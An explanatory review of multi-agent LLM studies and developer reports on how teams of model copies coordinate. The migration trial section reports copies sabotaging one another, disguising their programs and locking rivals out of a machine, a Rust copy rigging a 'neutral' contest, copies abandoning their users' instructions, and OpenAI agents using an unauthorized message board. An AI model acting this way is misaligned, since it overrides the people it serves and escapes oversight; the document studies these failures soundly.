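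Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The coordinating agents built their own tools and specialized in particular types of flaw, although they had started with the same weights and prompt. The forum and the freedom to choose may have helped them do this, but Anthropic didn't test these features separately. The trial also required little skill at working together, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage the other agents' work.

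### Five ways to produce a forecast

A new organization often changes what the agents can read as well as how they work together. It may give them more tool calls or longer transcripts, so any gain could come from the added information. Maksym Nechepurenko and Pavel Shuvalov try to control for this in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They treat coordination as a separate layer, which specifies who communicates with whom, who decides, how outputs are combined and when the work ends. Developers can change this layer without changing the model or the tools.

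The agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated the probability of each of 100 events listed on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The events took place after the model's training data ended, and the agents could not search the web. Every agent had the same tools, basic prompt and limit on answer length.

The researchers evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

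| Organization | How it produces a forecast | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Ensemble | Three agents answer separately and the system averages their answers | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator | A planner divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | 49,215 |
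| Debate | Three agents criticize one another's answers and revise their own | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Consensus | Three agents revise their answers until they nearly agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

None of the organizations beat the market prices, which scored 0.152. The differences between the organizations were too small to be statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming that consensus is worse than the others would take about 500 questions, and that separating most of the rest would take far more.

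They also divided the Brier score into three parts:

B = UNC + REL − RES

UNC is the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for every forecaster. REL measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies of events. RES measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. The researchers had predicted that forcing agents to agree would lower RES, and consensus did have the lowest RES, 0.094, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble.

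The paper counts three of its five predictions as upheld, which is generous. It predicted a very low REL for consensus, at least relative to the value the agents converged on, but the observed REL was the highest of the five. The order of the others may also change with more questions.

These results are consistent with the sufficiency version, since rearranging the copies made no clear difference. But the task required little coordination. All the agents saw the same question and could call the same tools, so none needed information that only another agent had. The comparison also didn't include one agent working alone, and the five organizations used very different numbers of tokens. The pipeline's slightly better score may be due to its using 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble.

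### A store that nobody said was shared

Agents can also coordinate through a shared record without sending messages. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues studied this in groups of four copies of the same model (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, 2026). Each agent received a short arithmetic problem and could save and read entries in a store. Two of the agents had halves of one problem. All four used the same store, but the prompts described it as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents.

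In one run with four GPT-6 Astra agents, the first had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither knew the other's number. All four agents looked in the shared store, found it empty and saved their own results. The first two then looked again, found each other's sums and reported the right product.

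The other two agents were working on separate number sequences, and both saved their answers as "eighth_term", so the second answer overwrote the first. The first agent later found 77 where it had saved 52, but it recognized the error and submitted its own answer. The name collision resembles the one in Anthropic's trial, where 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch.

The table gives the results for all nine models. "Saved" means at least one of the two partners put something in the store, "read" means at least one agent read an entry another agent had written, and "solved" means both partners gave the right answer.

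| Model | Saved | Read | Solved | Valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 50 | 34 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 45 | 15 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 | 26 | 12 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 6 | 1 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

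Abrahamsson and colleagues count a run as coordinated if any agent read another's entry. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in two of 50. The measure includes accidents such as the overwritten sequence answer, so the number of solved runs is a better guide to useful coordination.

The models that failed could read the store. When the researchers placed both partners' sums there in advance, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved all 50. In the ordinary runs, an agent's partner usually hadn't saved anything for it to find.

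An agent that believes it is alone has little reason to save a small sum to the store, because it can still see the number in its context. According to the prompt, the store was meant to spare long assignments from repeating intermediate work, and these assignments were short. The study doesn't establish why some models save their results anyway, but they don't seem to do it for a partner. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved in all 50 runs even when the researchers secretly gave each agent a private store, so their coordination was a by-product of keeping notes.

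Besides saving their results, agents had to check the store again, because they first looked before anyone had written to it. The prompt included the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, GPT-6 Astra's agents read one another's entries in one run of 50 instead of all 50. None of them looked again after their partner had saved its result, and many no longer saved anything. Removing the instruction made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5, because its agents rarely saved a result in either case.

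A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code or results. With the original prompts, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in four of 50. Removing the instruction again reduced GPT-6 Astra's total, this time to one. With the second researcher's own wording, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 41 runs but solved only 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost all 50 of its runs in that version because the software rejected any reply that had ordinary text before the required format.

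The failures in this study are not a fair test of the sufficiency version, because the agents didn't know that they had partners or a common goal. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to leave its result for a colleague might well have been enough. The successes are more informative, because they show that the effect of an organization depends on how the model in it tends to behave. Removing a single instruction can take one model from almost certain success to almost certain failure, while another model fails with or without that instruction.

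### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tested organization and model together on a much larger job. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and each swarm had a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic compared five models, with all the agents in a swarm running the same one, and three prompts:

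- a basic prompt that told the agents to form teams and work together
- a prompt that also prescribed the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing
- a prompt that made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it

The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games, which had confusing interfaces and ran at a speed unsuited to people. The models, however, worked together in very different ways, which Anthropic tracked with two measures.

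The first is the share of pull requests that the agents merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and it becomes part of the program only when someone merges it. If two agents change the same lines in different ways, their requests conflict and someone has to reconcile them, so a low share suggests that agents are interfering with each other's work.

The second measure, code sharing, shows how far agents work in the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction p of a file, others wrote 1 − p. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over all the files, weighted by p:

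code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that worked only in its own files scores 0, one that wrote half of every file it touched scores 0.5, and one that wrote a tenth of every file scores 0.9. An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores only 0.08, because its own file accounts for most of the average. Anthropic reports each swarm's median score.

| Models | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
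|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | few, especially in large swarms | agents worked in the same files |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | most | very little |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | most | higher |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged only a small fraction. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem because their agents hardly worked together. Each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely by itself, and changes to separate files rarely conflict. Only Sonnet 5's agents merged most of their requests while working on one another's files, and even they shared little code in absolute terms.

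Agents that keep to their own files aren't necessarily failing to coordinate. Human programmers also divide a program so that each person can work without disturbing the others, and a swarm that arrives at such a division has coordinated in a simple way. The agents still have to make the parts fit together, which neither measure captures. All the games were bad, so their quality doesn't show whether separate or shared files worked better.

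In the trial, appointing a chief executive didn't stop the older models from blocking each other, while replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 removed most of the conflicts without any change in organization. This is evidence against the view that the model matters less than the organization. The trial doesn't show that shared weights were responsible, since agents shared their weights just as fully in the worst swarms as in the best. The newer models had apparently learnt better ways of working in a common repository, which might work equally well in a mixed swarm, but Anthropic didn't test that here.

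The trial also had no unstructured swarms for comparison. Even the basic prompt told agents to form teams, and every swarm had a forum and a repository that detected conflicts. The other prompts added instructions that the agents could ignore, whereas ChatDev's new workflow enforced its rule through the software. Anthropic's charts average both measures over the three prompts, so they wouldn't show a modest effect of the prompts on merging or sharing. A stronger test would enforce a rule on Opus 4.6 agents, such as requiring each agent to resolve its conflicting requests before opening another, and measure whether their merge rate approached Sonnet 5's.

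## Teams of copies on open-ended work: laboratory trials and field reports

The agents in the fantasy-game swarms interfered with one another, although they all had the same assignment. In another trial, Anthropic had three copies of a model work for four hours on assignments that could not all succeed.

### Three copies, three instructions

Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each of several Claude models, always using three copies of the same model. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and a fourth machine held the Python backend of a web service (the part users don't see). Each copy had to migrate this backend to a different programming language, and at first had no indication that the others existed. Anthropic had noticed similar behaviour in real use.

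All the models quickly treated obstruction as deliberate and responded with sabotage. Copies disrupted one another's programs, disguised their own, and escalated when others retaliated. In many episodes, one copy won by locking the others out of the machine.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome: one copy settled the matter by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce (a resolution such as standing down), or the matter was still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

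The copies in an episode had the same weights and the same kind of job, but their instructions named different languages, which was enough to make them work against each other. Each copy's goal therefore came from its instructions rather than its weights. Dai's argument and the values-only version of the claim both assume that copies have the same goals, and this trial suggests that they do only while their instructions are compatible.

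No team could have satisfied all three orders, which is arguably the fault of whoever gave them. But large organizations do issue contradictory orders by accident, and their members then need to discover the contradiction quickly. A copy could have discovered it by considering what it would be doing in another copy's place. A colleague with a different order explains the lost work at least as well as a saboteur does. Anthropic suspects that models differ in how consistently they think about others' aims, and attributes the escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a failure to do this. The weights therefore influenced how a conflict ended, although they didn't determine what it was about. Anthropic reports no episodes with mixed models, so we can't tell whether three different models would have resolved the conflict sooner than three copies.

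The truce rate overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because in some episodes a copy of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

In many of the truces, the copies apologized in notes, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, the copy working in Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. The copies working in Go and TypeScript lost, handed over the backend and abandoned their users' instructions.

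These three copies were coherent in the sense that they ended up following one plan, but two of them did so by giving up what their users had asked for. Copies can therefore agree with each other without being loyal to the people they work for, and the firms that Dai describes need both agreement and loyalty. A record of who had ordered what, or a single owner for the backend, might have exposed the conflict before work began.

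### Parallel work and coordinated work

In Anthropic's search for software flaws, the agents had no such conflict, because one agent's success didn't prevent another's. The 45 agents with a forum found 266 flaws, while the independent agents found 21. Distinguishing parallel work from coordinated work helps in interpreting this gap. Agents work in parallel if each would do the same thing without the others, and they coordinate if one acts differently because of what another has done, for instance by skipping code that another agent has already searched.

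The independent agents worked only in parallel, while the agents with the forum could also communicate. Some of the forum agents' specialization may not have come from coordination, since an agent can build a tool or choose a directory without reading the forum.

Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. The 12 flaws that both found are less than 5% of the forum group's findings but more than half of the independent agents'. The forum group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and missed nine that they found.

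However, only the group with the forum could search outside the core directories, so the two groups are not directly comparable. Inside those directories, the forum group found roughly 4.9 flaws per million tokens, against 3.2 for the independent agents. The 4.9 figure understates the forum group's rate because it includes tokens the group spent elsewhere. Still, a difference of this size between two runs is weak evidence for either method.

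In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson, like Anthropic, reads the results as similar per token. He adds that the task may hide the value of coordination. If a flaw lies in one piece of code, an agent searching that code can find it alone. Communication matters more when an agent can use another's discovery to work out what to look for elsewhere.

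A fairer test would give 45 agents the same prompt, freedom and token budget, but no forum. If they found fewer distinct flaws, the difference would measure what communication had contributed. The difference might be large, because the copies' shared habits could lead them to search the same obvious places. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of starting with the same one of the 15 projects, and otherwise picks one of the other 14 at random. On average, 27 agents would start with that project, and about four projects would have no agents starting with them.

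The model mattered too. Agents running Opus 4.8 also had a forum, and they found 41 flaws.

### Four accounts from developers

Some developers have run teams of agents for far longer than most experiments last and have described what went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. The same week, Yan, writing for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Yan revised the argument ten months later in *Multi-Agents* (2026).

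Hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, spent close to a week writing a web browser. Lin describes the project briefly in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and discusses the designs that failed in *Towards self-driving codebases*. The fourth account, by Carlini, covers the C compiler.

| Project | Models | What failed | Structure that the developers added |
|---|---|---|---|
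| Research system | Claude Opus 4 as lead, Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest | Agents repeated one another's searches | Detailed assignments and rules on team size |
| Devin | Various | Parallel agents made choices that didn't fit together | One agent that writes, others that review or advise, and later a manager |
| Web browser | Mainly GPT-5.2, with different models for some roles | Twenty equal agents did the work of one to three | Planners that set tasks and workers that carry them out |
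| C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agents fixed the same bug, and new features broke old ones | Tests that split the work, automatic checks and specialist roles |

Only the compiler team consisted entirely of copies of one model. All the accounts come from people who built the systems, at companies that sell models or agents. None of these builders ran a whole project both with and without the new structure, so they can't separate its effect from the effects of better models, better instructions or chance. Their reports of failure are probably more reliable than their reports of success, because a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product. Cognition is a partial exception, since Yan's 2025 argument favoured the single-agent design the company was using.

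### Who does what

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search at the same time. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and the agents distracted one another with constant updates. The lead often gave its subagents instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

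These subagents were copies of Sonnet 4, and the vague instruction left them to divide the subject among themselves, which is hard for copies without labels. Anthropic now has the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic also prompts the lead to match effort to the question, using one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The subagents still couldn't coordinate during a search, and the lead had to wait for all of them to finish before it could redirect any.

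Lin's first design at Cursor had no lead agent. Agents of equal status read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded their choice. To prevent two agents from taking the same task, an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it, and more prompting didn't help. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting.

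Carlini reports no such trouble with the files his agents used to claim tasks, probably because each file covered a single task. An agent that failed to remove its file blocked only that task, whereas Cursor's agents all had to use the same file.

Lin then replaced the lock with a simpler rule, under which a change failed if someone else had edited the file in the meantime. But the agents kept choosing small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser. Shared weights could make this worse, because if every copy judges a task too risky, nobody attempts it, while a more varied group might include an agent that does. However, Lin doesn't say whether all twenty agents ran the same model, and he thinks they were avoiding conflict, which agents running different models might also do.

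The next design had a planner, an executor to carry out the plan, workers, and a judge to decide whether another round was needed. It solved many of the coordination problems but could go no faster than its slowest worker. Lin then removed the judge and had the executor do the planning as well. With so many duties, the executor paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself, and declared the project finished too early.

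In the final design, a root planner breaks the project into tasks and can hand whole areas to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that assigned the task. Workers don't communicate with one another and have no information about the larger system. They don't have to predict what other workers will do, so the design makes little use of any advantage that copies have in predicting one another.

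Lin notes that some human software teams work in a similar way, and suggests that the resemblance is emergent because nobody trained the models to do this. But people at Cursor chose the design after the agents had failed to organize themselves through the shared file, so its success is evidence about which structures work and provides little evidence about what agents do when no structure is imposed.

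Cursor's agents also failed the way Carlini's had on the Linux kernel. When Lin required every change to leave the code free of errors, one small mistake could hold up the whole project. Many agents then tried to fix it at once and ruined one another's work. Lin solved this by tolerating a small, steady number of errors, which agents repaired as they went. He also removed an agent that checked and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

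Carlini differentiated his agents partly by varying the tests they ran. This didn't require giving any of them a role. A fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something that worked before. The samples differed between agents, so the team as a whole still covered all the files.

Lin concludes that prompts matter more than either the model or the software around it, whereas in the fantasy-game trial changing the prompt made little difference and changing the model made a large one. However, the two developers changed their prompts in different ways. Anthropic named teams or appointed a chief executive, while Lin often told agents exactly what to do. For example, Lin's planners produced only a few tasks when told to generate many, but were much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

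### Choices that nobody states

Even when the work is clearly divided, each agent still has many choices to make. Yan imagines a team copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent makes the background and another makes the bird. If each sees only its own part of the assignment, the background may look like Super Mario and the bird may move wrongly. Giving both agents the full assignment helps, but the two parts can still clash in style because neither agent sees what the other has chosen.

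Yan concluded from this that agents should share their full traces rather than single messages, and that every action carries unstated decisions, which may conflict. He recommended that most developers use a single agent, with a second model to condense its history if the work gets too long.

Shared weights should be especially useful for unstated decisions, since copies with the same habits may choose the same style without discussing it. Yan's example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often copies would clash. Even with the same habits, a copy may not know what code already exists. Carlini found that language models often reimplement functions that the program already has, and he assigned one agent to merge the duplicates.

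By April 2026, Cognition had a manager version of Devin that divides large tasks among child agents. Yan reports that agents "assume they share state with their children when they don't". An agent that makes this mistake acts as though the child shared its context as well as its abilities, so it may leave out facts the child needs. Child agents also didn't, by default, send the manager messages to pass on to the rest of the team. Yan thinks this is because developers had never trained models in settings that required such messages.

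In 2025, Yan expected agents to learn to communicate with one another "for free" as they got better at communicating with people. He found the models of 2026 better at summarizing what they know for a collaborator, but each of these problems still took dedicated work to fix.

### A second copy as reviewer

Yan's revised rule is that several agents can contribute ideas to a task as long as only one of them changes the code. In his main example, one agent writes a change and another reviews it for errors. The reviewer finds two bugs per change on average, and about 58% of them are severe. Review works best when the reviewer starts with none of the writer's context, although Yan had expected agents to need as much shared context as possible.

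Yan gives two reasons. The writer may have worked for hours, and models make worse decisions as their contexts get longer. A reviewer without the writer's instructions may also question a choice the writer accepted because the user asked for it. He adds that running the same model in both roles biases the reviewer towards the writer's work less than one might think, because an agent's behaviour depends on its context.

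This is good evidence that a copy can catch another copy's mistakes, but the number of bugs found doesn't show how many both agents missed. A fresh context helps the reviewer catch errors that come from the writer's context, but it can't be relied on for errors that come from the weights, which the two agents share. For this reason, Anderson is more cautious than Yan and argues that an agent that monitors others for misbehaviour should always run a different model, ideally from a different family, because copies may go wrong together. Cognition could settle the question for code review by planting known bugs in a set of changes and comparing how many a copy and an equally capable different model miss.

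Cognition also lets one agent consult another that runs a different model. Yan reports that pairing Claude and GPT models this way improved results on the hardest problems, because some models are better at finding bugs and others at writing tests. Lin also came to use a different model for each role. These developers apparently valued differences in skill more than any ease of coordination between copies, but neither published a comparison with a team of copies.

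### Results and costs

Anthropic's research system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal tests. It did best on questions that split easily into parts, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. But the research organization Epoch AI points out that the system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of a different test, of web search, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

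Much of the gain may therefore come from doing more work. A team can be a good way to use more tokens because a single context eventually fills up. This advantage comes from having several contexts and doesn't require the agents to think alike. Anthropic also says that teams are a poor fit for work in which agents depend heavily on one another, including most coding.

Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, at a peak of roughly 1,000 changes an hour. These figures measure activity, and the resulting browser was limited. Fortune (2026) said such swarms were not ready for business use. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that he had built the browser to observe how agents behave in large groups and had never meant people to use it.

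The compiler is the best evidence that copies can work with little structure. Carlini's sixteen agents wrote its 100,000 lines of code without a manager, in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, for about $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a competent textbook implementation.

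A compiler is an unusually favourable job, however. Yan notes that both the browser and the compiler had simple success criteria that a program could check, which most real software lacks. Each agent could use the tests to see what was broken and whether it had fixed it, which replaced some of a manager's work. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and thought the tests had to be nearly perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. The checks helped, but new work still frequently broke existing features, and he believed the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, so neither the tests nor the organization could make up for a weaker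 model.

### A structure that agents made themselves

In all these projects, people supplied at least some of the structure. Agents can also create their own. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organized themselves through a message board that nobody had authorized. They coordinated spontaneously, but they relied on a structure they had made, so the case doesn't show that shared weights can replace structure. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, agents that share weights but lack such training might be less likely to follow one another.
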